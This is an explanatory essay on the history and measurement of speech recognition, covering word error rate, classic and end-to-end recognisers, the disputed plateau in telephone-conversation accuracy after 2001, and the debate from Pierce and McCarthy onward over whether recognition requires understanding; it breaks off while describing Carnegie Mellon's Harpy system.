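# Can a learning system get stuck in one skill? The case of speech recognition

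## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition uses a machine to convert recorded speech into written words. Dictation software, captions and voice assistants depend on it. The idea is older than the digital computer. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces it to Radio Rex, a celluloid toy dog from the 1920s. A spring moved the dog in response to sound energy at 500 hertz, roughly the lowest resonance of the vowel in "Rex". By 1952, a machine at Bell Labs could recognize the ten digits, spoken by one person, with 97 to 99% accuracy. Ordinary conversation between two people has proved far harder to recognize.

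For roughly a decade around 2000, the error rates of the best machines on telephone conversations seemed to stop falling, at several times the human rate. Some researchers concluded that machines could not improve further without understanding what people were talking about, since people use grammar and meaning to correct what they mishear. Others blamed the statistical models, the amount of data or the way the field measured its progress. The episode bears on whether one skill can stall while others advance, and whether a machine must understand language to get past such a stall. The answers to both questions depend on measured error rates, which are more complicated than they look.

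### Counting errors

The standard measure is the word error rate. A person writes down what the speaker said, which gives the reference transcript. A scoring program then lines up the machine's transcript against it and finds the smallest number of word changes that separate the two. A change can be a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). The formula is:

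word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ (number of words in the reference transcript)

Suppose someone says "recognize speech" and the machine writes "wreck a nice beach". The reference has two words. Both are wrong in the transcript, so there are two substitutions, and the transcript has two extra words, so there are two insertions. The word error rate is 100 × (2 + 2) ÷ 2, or 200%. The rate can exceed 100% because the formula divides by the length of the reference, and there is no limit to how many extra words a machine can produce.

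Real transcripts can be nearly as bad. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call in which "the phone is I left the portable phone upstairs" became "the fullest I love to portable form of stores". The whole 13-word utterance had six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the error rate was 76.9%. The rate for a whole test set is an average over thousands of such utterances. The best single system in the March 2000 evaluation by NIST (2000), the US standards agency, came from Cambridge University. It had 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions, for a total of 25.4%. The reference had 42,993 words, so the system made about 10,900 errors, and 64.9% of the utterances contained at least one.

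Before scoring, the evaluators normalise both transcripts so that a machine is not penalised for a variant spelling of "uh-huh" or for writing "um" instead of "uh". Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, corrected the reference transcripts of the best-known conversational test and departed from the official scoring method. They found that even commercial systems could then achieve word error rates below 5%. Part of what the official method counts as machine error is therefore error or arbitrariness in the measurement. This makes little difference when machines get a quarter of the words wrong, but at error rates around 5% it can decide which system holds the record.

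Word error rate also gives every word the same weight. Missing "Tuesday" counts the same as missing "of", though only missing "Tuesday" is likely to make somebody miss an appointment. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers generally agree a weighted measure would be better, but have not found one that suits every use.

### The classic recogniser

From the 1980s to about 2012, most speech recognisers shared one design. They began by cutting the sound into short, overlapping slices called frames. Each frame usually covered about 25 milliseconds, and a new one started every 10 milliseconds (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*). The recogniser then reduced each frame to a short list of numbers describing how much energy the sound had at different frequencies and how that energy was changing. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky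 and Martin, 2007) describes a version with 39 numbers per frame, so a second of speech became 100 lists of 39 numbers.

The task is then to find the most probable string of words given the sound, written P(words | sound). Estimating that directly is awkward, so the design turns it around with Bayes' rule:

P(words | sound) = P(sound | words) × P(words) ÷ P(sound)

The sound is the same whichever words the machine is considering, so P(sound) cannot change the ranking and drops out. What remains is a product of two terms:

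best word string = the one with the highest P(sound | words) × P(words)

The acoustic model supplies P(sound | words), a score for how well the sound fits a proposed string of words. The language model supplies P(words), the probability of that string regardless of the sound. Suppose the acoustic model gives the recording three times the probability under "wreck a nice beach" as under "recognize speech", but the language model gives "recognize speech" fifty times the probability of "wreck a nice beach". Multiplying the two scores puts "recognize speech" ahead by about 17 to 1, so the machine prints it even though "wreck a nice beach" fits the sound better.

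The acoustic side was based on the hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a chain of states, each standing for a speech sound or part of one. "Six," for example, is an S, a short I, a K and another S. At every frame the process either stays in its present state or moves to the next, with a certain probability, so the same chain can fit both a drawled "six" and a clipped one. Each state also has its own probability of producing any given list of numbers for a frame. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state, and "hidden" because the machine observes the frames and has to infer the states behind them. A training algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusted the probabilities to fit many hours of transcribed speech.

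Finding the best string is a large search problem. With a vocabulary of 64,000 words, there are about 10^48 possible strings of ten words, so no machine can score them all. Recognisers instead build candidates from left to right and drop the unpromising ones as they go. Huang and colleagues credit Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, with introducing beam search, the most widely used way of doing this. Pruning may remove the best string if its first words score badly, even if its later words would have made up for them.

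### N-gram models and perplexity

The language model in the classic design was usually an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. A bigram model looks back one word and a trigram model looks back two. The probabilities are calculated by counting words in a body of text. The n-gram chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) uses questions that people asked a restaurant information system in Berkeley. In those questions, "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 0.33. Multiplying the probabilities of each word in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. The model can therefore rate "I will be back soonish" as more probable than the similar-sounding "I will be bassoon dish".

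A bigram table captures some grammar without being given any rules (a verb usually follows "to"), along with facts about the world, such as what Berkeley diners like to eat. But a trigram model uses only the previous two words, so it cannot take into account the topic of the conversation or the subject of a long sentence. With a longer window, there is soon too little text to estimate the probabilities. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million word pairs, and most acceptable pairs never occur in them. N-gram models therefore also need smoothing, which moves a little probability from sequences that occurred in training to those that did not.

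Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. It is the number of equally likely next words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. For a text of N words:

perplexity = (1 ÷ probability of the whole text) ^ (1/N)

In a toy language with three equally likely words, red, blue and green, the perplexity is 3. If a model instead gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is about 1.9, because most of the words are red, which the model rated as likely. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on other articles from the newspaper. The perplexity was 962 with no context, 170 with one word of context, and 109 with two. Most of the gain came from the single preceding word, which helps explain why such a crude model stayed in use for so long.

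For comparison, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports a perplexity of 69 on conversational transcripts for the first-pass n-gram model in Microsoft's telephone speech recogniser, which used a vocabulary of 30,500 words. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and here the texts differ as well, so the two sets of figures do not show that conversation is easier to predict than newspaper prose. A lower perplexity also does not guarantee fewer recognition errors. A better guess about the next word helps only when two candidates sound alike and the model improves on that particular choice.

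### End-to-end recognisers

A modern end-to-end recogniser replaces most of this machinery with one neural network, which engineers train on recordings paired with their transcripts. In the common encoder-decoder form, the encoder turns the frames into an internal representation of the sound, and the decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, in letters or fragments of words. The probability of each piece depends on the sound and on everything the decoder has written so far. This form needs no pronunciation dictionary or hidden Markov model. OpenAI trained its Whisper system this way, using 680,000 hours of speech for the second version. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time.

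End-to-end systems still contain a language model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a decoder that conditions on its own earlier output is itself a language model, learned from the transcripts as a by-product. Engineers can often improve results a little further by having a separate model, trained on far more text, rescore the best few candidates. In the classic design, a researcher could measure how much the language model contributed by swapping it and leaving the acoustic model alone. This is harder in an end-to-end network, where the two are mixed together in the same weights.

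### Switchboard, CallHome and the human baseline

The difficulty of recognizing speech depends heavily on who is talking to whom. Around 2006, good systems had word error rates of roughly 0.5% on strings of digits, 3% on newspaper text read aloud, 10% on broadcast news and 20% on telephone conversation, according to Jurafsky and Martin's earlier draft. People speak more slowly and clearly to a machine than to each other. The debate over whether progress stalled is mostly about conversation, and the evidence comes from two collections of American telephone calls.

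Texas Instruments recorded Switchboard, the older of the two collections, in 1990 and 1991 with money from DARPA, the US military research agency. Godfrey and Holliman (1993), in *Switchboard-1 Release 2*, describe about 2,400 calls among 543 speakers, some 260 hours in all. A computer connected each caller to a second person, proposed one of about 70 topics and recorded each speaker on a separate channel. No two people talked together more than once, so the calls are between strangers. CallHome has 120 calls of up to 30 minutes. Canavan, Graff and colleagues (2026), in *CALLHOME American English Second Edition*, report that most participants called family or close friends and talked about whatever they liked.

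The usual test set, from NIST's evaluation in 2000, has 20 conversations from Switchboard and 20 from CallHome, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* (2002). That is under four hours of audio, and much of the field's reputation has depended on results from it. The Switchboard half also makes machines look better than they are. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, a paper from IBM, point out that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training recordings, some of them in as many as eight conversations. The CallHome half is more casual in style than most of the speech the machine was trained on.

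To judge a machine's score, researchers need a human baseline, which is the error rate of people on the same recordings, scored in the same way. For years researchers quoted a human error rate of 4%, which Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication" with no published measurement to support it. They measured their own baseline by adding the test audio, without comment, to the weekly batch that Microsoft sent to a transcription company. One person transcribed each segment from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the transcript. The transcribers heard the same isolated segments as the machine, one speaker's channel at a time.

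Saon and colleagues asked for more careful transcription. Three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, each produced a full transcript, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked all three. In the first pass, they listened three or four times and took 12 to 14 times the length of the recording. The two teams measured different human error rates, especially on CallHome. Neither figure is the single human error rate, because Microsoft measured professionals doing their ordinary work, while IBM measured selected professionals working with extra care. Neither team measured people listening once, in real time, as they do on the telephone.

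### What "plateau" can mean

A plateau is a long period in which more effort, data or computing brings little measured improvement in a skill. People have used the word for three different observations about speech recognition.

One is that a single system's learning curve flattens, so its error rate falls by less and less as engineers train it more. Xiong and colleagues saw this on a small scale in one stage of their training, where most of the gain usually came within the first 24 to 48 hours of speech. A flat curve like this applies only to one model and one kind of training, and another model might keep improving with the same recordings.

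A field's best score on one test can also level off. A chart in Huang and colleagues plots word error rates by test and year from 1988, as the annual evaluations moved from read sentences to broadcasts and then to conversation. Each line connects results from different systems built by different teams, so its slope reflects funding and fashion as well as what the methods could do. Mistakes in the reference transcripts can also flatten a line. Whether the line for conversational speech went flat after 2001 is disputed.

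A lasting gap between machine and human performance can exist with or without a flat curve. Machines may improve every year and still make more errors than people, or their error rate may level off at the human level, which few would call a failure. The argument that machines need understanding rests mainly on the gap, because a lower human error rate on the same audio shows that the words were recoverable. A flat curve alone might mean only that the recordings are too poor for anyone to do better.

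## Whether speech recognition really stalled after 2001

The claim that speech recognition stalled rests mostly on NIST's chart of the lowest error rates in the tests it had run since 1987. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a slide based on the chart's 1999 version, begins with Resource Management. In that test, people read aloud sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later tests used spoken questions about air travel, newspaper text read aloud, radio and television broadcasts, and the Switchboard telephone calls.

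### NIST's changing tests

No line on the chart covers the whole period, because the task kept changing. According to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an article on the NIST tests, funding programme managers generally set a harder task once researchers had clearly made progress on the old one.

The tests on read news, which began around 1992, gave every team the same well-controlled recordings, but the speakers were all reading from a text, and there was no telephone noise or background music. In 1995 a pilot test used *Marketplace*, a business programme on public radio, and the best system had an error rate of 27%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on broadcast news in general was 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998. The winning system in 1998, from IBM, took about 2,000 times the length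 of a recording to transcribe it. Another system took only about ten times the length and still had an error rate of 16.1%, roughly equal to the best result at any speed a year earlier.

Error rates for conversation started much higher. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) gives an error rate of about 78% for the first published result on Switchboard, from 1993. The team that produced that result was mainly trying to identify topics and speakers, and had trained its system on only a small part of the collection. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives 43% for a strong system in 1995, which the speech researcher Richard Lippmann compared with a human error rate of about 4%. By 2000, Cambridge University's system had reached 19.3% on the Switchboard half of that year's test. People also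 found the calls hard to transcribe. *Transcription Problems*, from ISIP, the Mississippi State University group that re-transcribed the collection, puts the error rate in the human transcripts at about 8%.

Then the task changed again. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests of English telephone conversation in April 2002, spring 2003 and October 2004. The tests of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings. In an early trial with meetings, NIST found that systems did about as well as on telephone calls when each speaker had a microphone close to the mouth, but the error rate nearly doubled with a single distant microphone. A field that moves from telephone calls to distant microphones will therefore report more errors, even if its systems have improved.

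### Fortner's essay

In May 2010, the writer Robert Fortner published *Rest in Peas*, an essay arguing that speech recognition had died without anyone noticing. He illustrated it with the Switchboard line from NIST's chart. He wrote that accuracy "topped out at 80%" in 2001, while people reach as much as 98%, so machines made ten times as many errors. Adding data or computing power "made no difference". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked again in 2006 and found no change.

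Fortner said the institutions had also given up. DARPA "declared victory and withdrew", and Microsoft persisted for longer but no longer had a project aimed at human-level recognition. He wrote that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002. Machines did well only when the vocabulary was narrow, as with digits spoken into a telephone.

He attributed the stall to machines' lack of understanding. He argued that the sound does not carry enough information to identify the words reliably, and that statistics about which words go together cannot fill the gap. A recogniser that chooses the most likely phrase tends to replace an unusual word with a common one that sounds similar, and the unusual word often carries the meaning. He did not expect more text to solve this, because Google's collection of a trillion words is tiny compared with the estimate he cited of 10^570 possible sentences.

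Efforts to supply the missing knowledge had also disappointed Fortner. His main example was MindNet, a Microsoft project that used dictionaries, and later encyclopedias, to link each word to the words in its definitions. Given "The driver struck the ball", MindNet could connect "driver" to "golf" and "golf" to "ball", and so identify the driver as a golf club. But the sentence could also describe a motorist who ran into a crowd at a dance. Microsoft shelved the project in 2005. A Cambridge professor whom Fortner quoted said that parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, were only about 80% right on unrestricted text.

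The essay was widely read. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post by the programmer Jeff Atwood, repeated the 80% figure and added some errors Atwood had run into himself, including a search for "balloon boy" that his phone transcribed as "blue boy". The post also includes a result that suggests the technology was still improving. In 2004 Mike Bliss read a poem to his dictation software, which turned "it tries to understand" into "it tries to oven". He repeated the experiment in 2008, and after five minutes of training on his voice the software got all but two words right. One poem read by one person is weak evidence, and the training may account for much of the difference.

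### The replies of 2010

The most damaging reply came from Mark Bahner, a reader commenting on Econlib (2010), an economics site where a blogger had endorsed the essay. Bahner called Fortner's graph "a pretty egregious cherry-pick". Its Switchboard line ended in 2002, so it could hardly show what happened after 2001. Fortner had also left out another line for conversational speech, which continued to 2004 and was still improving. Bahner admitted that he would have let the essay pass if it had agreed with his own view that better hardware could make up for a lack of better software. But he was right about the dates, since NIST's list has telephone tests in 2003 and 2004.

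Bahner's other evidence was weaker. He cited Nuance's claim that its dictation program, NaturallySpeaking, was 99% accurate as soon as a user installed it. Even if that is true, it applies to one person dictating to a machine, and Fortner was writing mainly about conversation.

People in the industry, such as Roberto Pieraccini of the company SpeechCycle, objected to this standard. In *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a column in *Speech Technology* magazine, he wrote that recognisers are imperfect tools and that the job is to find good uses for them. He compared calling the field dead because no machine understands speech like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot reach the moon. He added that an accuracy figure means nothing without a defined task, and that well-tuned commercial systems averaged above 90%. He agreed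 that DARPA had ended some projects in 2001, mainly on systems that hold a dialogue with the user, but said that the attacks of September 11 had redirected the money, much of it to a large programme for interpreting speech and text in many languages.

Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* accepted that the error rate had levelled off near 20%, but objected that Fortner had ignored mobile phones, where people could use speech without dictating at length. A reader in the *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* discussion passed on a correction from people who worked on parsers, who said the best ones were 88 to 95% accurate.

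The dispute was about whether speech recognition was getting better at conversation. Bahner's objection addressed this, and the test results from 2000 to 2004 show that he was right. Pieraccini and Gizmodo showed only that speech recognition was useful and that people were still working on it. A telephone line that gives flight times can work well for years without machines getting any better at handling gossip between two friends.

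### Error rates from 2000 to 2004

The lowest error rate in NIST's test of English telephone conversation was 25.4% in 2000, 23.9% in 2002, 20.4% in 2003 and 15.2% in 2004. The apparent plateau between 2000 and 2002 is hard to interpret because the two tests used different mixes of calls. The 2000 test included CallHome, while the 2002 test combined calls from the original Switchboard collection, calls from a later Switchboard collection and calls made on mobile phones. Cambridge's system, which won in 2002, had an error rate of 19.8% on the original Switchboard calls, 24.3% on the later ones and 27.0% on the mobile ones. With differences this large, a change in the mix can hide an improvement or create the appearance of one.

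Comparing systems on the same recordings is safer. Hain and colleagues also ran Cambridge's 2002 system on the Switchboard calls from the 2000 test, and its error rate was 16.4%, compared with the 19.3% Cambridge had scored two years earlier. They had used these recordings while developing the system, which probably lowered its error rate a little. Even so, the system made about 15% fewer errors on the same calls where accuracy had supposedly stopped improving.

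Progress before 2001 was also less even than the chart suggests. In NIST's 2000 results, a system that the company Dragon had built for the 1998 evaluation had an error rate of 30.0%. The new systems from AT&T, BBN and SRI ranged from 29.0 to 30.2%, so three established teams did little or no better than a two-year-old system. Only Cambridge was well ahead. The lowest error rate in each year can fall because one team has done well, even when most of the others have barely improved.

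The largest gains came under a DARPA programme called EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), which ran from 2002 to 2004. DARPA was therefore paying for work on telephone conversation after the date at which Fortner said accuracy had flattened, which contradicts part of his account. The programme had a progress test on which a team could compare its systems from different years. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) describes the joint system of BBN, an American company, and LIMSI, a French laboratory. Its error rate on the progress test fell from 17.5% in 2003 to 13.5% in 2004, while the computing time needed for each minute of speech fell from eight hours to about 18 minutes.

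*Advances in transcription of broadcast news and conversational telephone speech* (Matsoukas, Gauvain and colleagues, 2006) reports that the same two organisations cut their errors on the progress tests by 51% for telephone conversation and 47% for broadcast news between May 2002 and September 2004. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) also reports progress. On the recordings from the 2003 evaluation, IBM's 2004 system had an error rate of 16.1%, compared with 20.4% for the best system of 2003.

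| Recordings | Earlier error rate | Later error rate | Fall in errors | Source of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard calls from the 2000 test | 19.3% (2000) | 16.4% (2002) | 15% | Hain and colleagues |
| 2003 telephone test | 20.4% (2003) | 16.1% (2004) | 21% | Chen and colleagues |
| EARS progress test, telephone | 17.5% (2003) | 13.5% (2004) | 23% | Prasad and colleagues |

These results also contradict the claim that more data made no difference. EARS funded a large new collection of telephone calls, named Fisher, and Prasad and colleagues measured its effect. Trained on about 370 hours of older calls, their system had an error rate of 24.6% on the 2003 test. Adding the transcripts of 1,930 hours of Fisher calls to the language model's training data lowered the rate to 23.3%. Adding the audio to the acoustic model's training data instead lowered it to 23.0%, and adding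 both lowered it to 21.5%. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect at IBM, where increasing the data from 360 to 2,100 hours lowered the error rate of one version of the system from 30.2% to 25.9%. They judged that the data had contributed about as much as the improvements in their algorithms.

Adding training data did bring diminishing returns. In earlier experiments at Cambridge, tripling the training speech from 20 hours lowered the error rate by more than four percentage points, but tripling it again lowered it by only 1.6. Someone who saw only the second result might well conclude that more data had stopped helping. EARS got its gains by increasing the training data about sixfold, which was expensive.

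Limited computing power also made some experiments difficult. A third EARS team, from SRI, the International Computer Science Institute and the University of Washington, used neural networks to extract extra information from the sound before passing it to a conventional recogniser. This lowered the team's error rate on the 2004 test from 20.3% to 18.3%, according to *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW* (Stolcke, Chen and colleagues, 2006). The team first estimated that training the networks on 2,000 hours of speech would take 18 months. It finished in time only by speeding up the software and starting the training on a small part of the data.

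### The years without a test

NIST's series included no tests of English telephone conversation after October 2004, so there is no official score for the second half of the decade. Fortner may have been right about this period. The Carnegie Mellon check he mentioned dates from 2006, and the progress made under EARS does not show that progress continued after the programme ended.

By 2015, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, several laboratories could easily reach error rates of 12 to 14% on Switchboard with neural-network systems much simpler than earlier record holders. Cambridge had scored 16.4% on the Switchboard calls in 2002. If the 21% improvement that IBM measured between 2003 and 2004 had carried over to those calls, the best systems of 2004 would have scored about 13%. The lowest achievable error rate may therefore have changed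 little between the end of EARS and the neural-network gains after 2010. This is only a guess, because IBM measured its improvement on Fisher calls, and the gain on Switchboard may have been smaller.

Speech recognition therefore did not stall from 2001 to 2004, when errors on the same recordings fell by a fifth or more in a single year. It may have stalled from 2005 to 2010, but the test that would have shown whether it did was no longer run. There is better evidence for a gap between machines and people than for a lack of progress, although Fortner exaggerated the gap. His figure of 98% accuracy for people implies an error rate of 2%, half the usual estimate of 4%. Even using the 4% estimate, the best system in the 2004 test made almost four times as many errors as a person.

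## The view that recognition requires understanding

Fortner's explanation of the gap between machines and people was about forty years old when he gave it. In October 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, published a three-page letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that no machine could transcribe ordinary speech until it had roughly the intelligence of a native speaker and the same command of the language.

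### Pierce's letter

Pierce started from how people listen. His abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces in a set of slides, quotes the psychologist William James's remark that "much of what we think we hear is supplied from our memory". Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, recounts his main example. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner who speaks fluent English cannot. The foreigner hears the same sound and knows the grammar and most of the words. Pierce argued that native speakers constantly guess what people are talking about, and guess well enough to be sure of what they heard.

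The example has another possible explanation. Native speakers have also heard far more spoken English, so they may be better at telling its sounds apart in noise, whatever they know about the topic.

Pierce concluded that a "general phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says to it, was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of language. He left open whether voice control might be worth paying for in narrower uses.

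Pierce also had a low opinion of the people in the field. In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, Mark Liberman quotes Pierce's description of most of them as "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Pierce said they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failure. This complaint does not depend on the argument about understanding, because researchers could answer it by running better experiments even if their machines understood nothing.

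The letter had a large effect, partly because of Pierce's reputation. He had supervised the team that developed the transistor, and in 1966 he had chaired the committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. According to Furui, Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition research for several years. Liberman writes that for about a decade most American companies and academics left the field or kept to small problems, such as recognizing isolated words from a short list, spoken by one person.

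### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted a reply in November 1969. He wrote that Pierce's influence over research funding was a stronger reason to answer him than Pierce's arguments were. He then went through the letter in order.

| Pierce's point | McCarthy's answer |
|---|---|
| Researchers choose the subject because it is glamorous and attracts money | Pierce gives no argument for this, so no reply is possible |
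| People already communicate well with computers through keyboards, cards and screens | Most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type |
| A general phonetic typewriter needs a native speaker's intelligence | Transcription does often require understanding, but nobody knows how often |
| Builders of recognisers learn little about speech | Most of them are learning about speech, and also about programming for very complex conditions |
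| The results of their experiments are obscure | Regrettably true, because computer science has not yet settled what a good experiment is |
| About 95% accuracy on small vocabularies has no economic use | It is not good enough yet, but computers ten times as powerful and programs that display what they heard could make it useful |

The row about the phonetic typewriter is the important one because McCarthy conceded most of it. He agreed that speakers often leave out sounds that a word should contain, and that turning their speech into standard written English often requires understanding. He gave four reasons for continuing anyway. Sound and grammar together might be enough for much of spoken English. A machine could write down the sounds actually made and leave a human reader or another program to make sense of them. Research on meaning was progressing, though even more slowly than research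 on speech. Engineers could connect the two later.

McCarthy's remaining reason, which mattered most in the next few years, was that when somebody talks to a computer about a particular task, the computer can have all the information a person would have about which requests make sense. A program that looks up documents does not need to know about trains or the weather. He was therefore disputing how much understanding a useful machine needed, and he accepted that a fully general one would need a good deal.

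He called it disingenuous of Pierce to present the letter as an appeal to researchers when he had already ended speech recognition work at his own laboratory. He thought the letter was really meant for the people who funded such research.

### The argument in four steps

Pierce did not set out his argument formally, but it comes to this:

1. The sound of ordinary speech does not contain enough information to identify the words.
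2. People supply what is missing from grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world.
3. Nobody can give a machine enough of that knowledge without giving it general intelligence.
4. Machines will therefore stay well short of human accuracy until they have general intelligence.

The claim about sound is true of some words, such as "pair" and "pear," which sound the same through any microphone. Pierce believed much more broadly that English in general is not recognizable word by word. Listening experiments can measure how much people rely on context.

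Pierce's argument is weakest where it infers what machines must do from what people do. Even if people repair a muffled sentence by thinking about its meaning, a machine might make the same repair in a simpler way. An n-gram model assigns a higher probability to "recognize speech" than to "wreck a nice beach" by using word counts, without any information about what a beach is. Pierce's argument must also assume that such substitutes stop improving well below human accuracy.

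Fortner's point about unusual words is a reasonable defence of that assumption. If word counts fail mainly on the words that matter most, a substitute for understanding could remove most errors and still leave the ones that ruin the meaning.

### AI-complete problems and the box in the pen

Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require solving artificial intelligence as a whole. They took the name from the "NP-complete" problems of computing theory, where a fast method for any one problem would provably give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has proved anything similar about AI-complete problems, so calling speech recognition AI-complete is a conjecture about how hard it is.

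The standard example comes from machine translation. In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel imagined a story in which a child called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means something to write with or an enclosure for small children, because many languages use different words for the two. English readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, and that a box cannot be inside something smaller.

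Grammar does not help, since both meanings of "pen" are nouns. The neighbouring words do not help either, because "in the pen" is also a normal phrase when the thing inside is ink. Somebody could add a rule about the sizes of boxes and pens, but the next sentence might depend on the weight of a piano or on what time schools close. Bar-Hillel thought that a translating machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he dismissed building one as fantasy.

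The example does not apply directly to speech, because a recogniser, unlike a translator, can print "pen" without identifying which kind the speaker means. It faces a similar difficulty only when the two possibilities are spelled differently. Suppose a shop assistant hears "put the pair back on the shelf". In a shoe shop the word is "pair", and at a greengrocer's it is probably "pear". The acoustic model must give both versions the same score, so the choice depends on the language model. A trigram model uses only the nearest words, which are the same in both shops, so it will print the same word in both and be wrong in one of them.

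Cases like this show that transcription sometimes depends on knowing the situation. They do not show that it depends on everything a person knows, and they are rarer than ambiguities of meaning. The argument that speech recognition is AI-complete is therefore weaker than the same argument about translation. If that argument were correct, speech recognition would plateau below the human level until machines had nearly all other human mental skills.

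### ARPA's speech understanding project

The first large attempt to build machines on this principle began two years after Pierce's letter, when ARPA (later DARPA) asked a group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University whether a useful system was feasible. According to KubeDojo's history *The DARPA SUR Program*, the group first considered a vocabulary of 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973, but decided that three years was not enough. It instead recommended aiming for about 1,000 words by 1976, with an artificially restricted grammar, a quiet room, a good microphone and cooperative speakers.

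The group also changed what counted as an error. It allowed fewer than 10% semantic errors, meaning sentences the machine misinterpreted in a way that would lead to the wrong action. A machine could get a word wrong and still pass if it retrieved the right documents. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), a paper from Bell Labs, later defined understanding similarly, as turning speech into appropriate actions. By this definition, a machine can understand requests about documents without anything like general intelligence, a possibility McCarthy had pointed to.

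ARPA funded several teams from 1971 to 1976. The Stanford Research Institute said its approach was distinctive because it used grammar and meaning to guide the analysis of the sound. Its system never became fully operational with a large vocabulary.

Hearsay-I, an early system at Carnegie Mellon, used knowledge of the situation to help it recognize speech. When the task was to recognize spoken chess moves, it used the position on the board to reject interpretations that made no sense. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy reports a word error rate of 7% on the chess task, against 45% over a wide range of tasks. The difference cannot be credited to chess knowledge alone, because the developers had also trained the system more carefully for chess.

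### How Hearsay-II combined its knowledge

Hearsay-II, which followed, had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Its designers divided the work among programs called knowledge sources, each responsible for one kind of evidence. The programs communicated through a shared database called the blackboard, where each could record a hypothesis or change the score of an existing one.

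Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe how the system processed the 2.25-second spoken question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" One program cut the sound into segments and compared each with 98 labels for speech sounds. Another grouped the segments into types of syllable. A third looked up words containing those syllables, and typically proposed about 50 of the system's 1,011 words at each position. Other programs joined neighbouring words into possible phrases, predicted what could come before or after a phrase, and checked the predictions against the sound.

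The system could start with a few words it had identified confidently in the middle of a sentence and extend them in both directions, because a scheduler estimated which action would be most useful and ran that one next. In one experiment this method had an error rate of 33%, compared with 53% when the search started from the beginning of the sentence. It also took 30% less processing time on the sentences that both methods got right.

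Much of the knowledge was in the grammar. It had categories such as "topic", "author" and "year", so it could require an author's name where an ordinary grammar would accept any noun. On average, only 17 of the 1,011 words could follow a given word.

Hearsay-II badly needed this help. Before the grammar was applied, its lists of candidate words included only about 75% of the words people had said. When the right word was on the list, it ranked between fourth and fifth on average, against about 20 wrong candidates for the same stretch of sound. These figures measure how well one program analysed sound in 1976. Pierce could have cited them as evidence that the sound is not enough, but a better program might have found more in the same recordings.

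### How Harpy met the target

Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, used the same vocabulary as Hearsay-II, the same kind of grammar and the same programs for cutting up and labelling the sound. But while Hearsay-II used its knowledge sources as it worked on a sentence, Harpy's developers combined nearly all the knowledge in advance into a single network containing every sentence the machine could accept.

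They first turned the grammar into a network of words. In a tiny version, "please help me" and "please show us everything" might share the node for "please". A program then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the connections between words to allow for how sounds change when one word runs into the next. The full network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computing to build.

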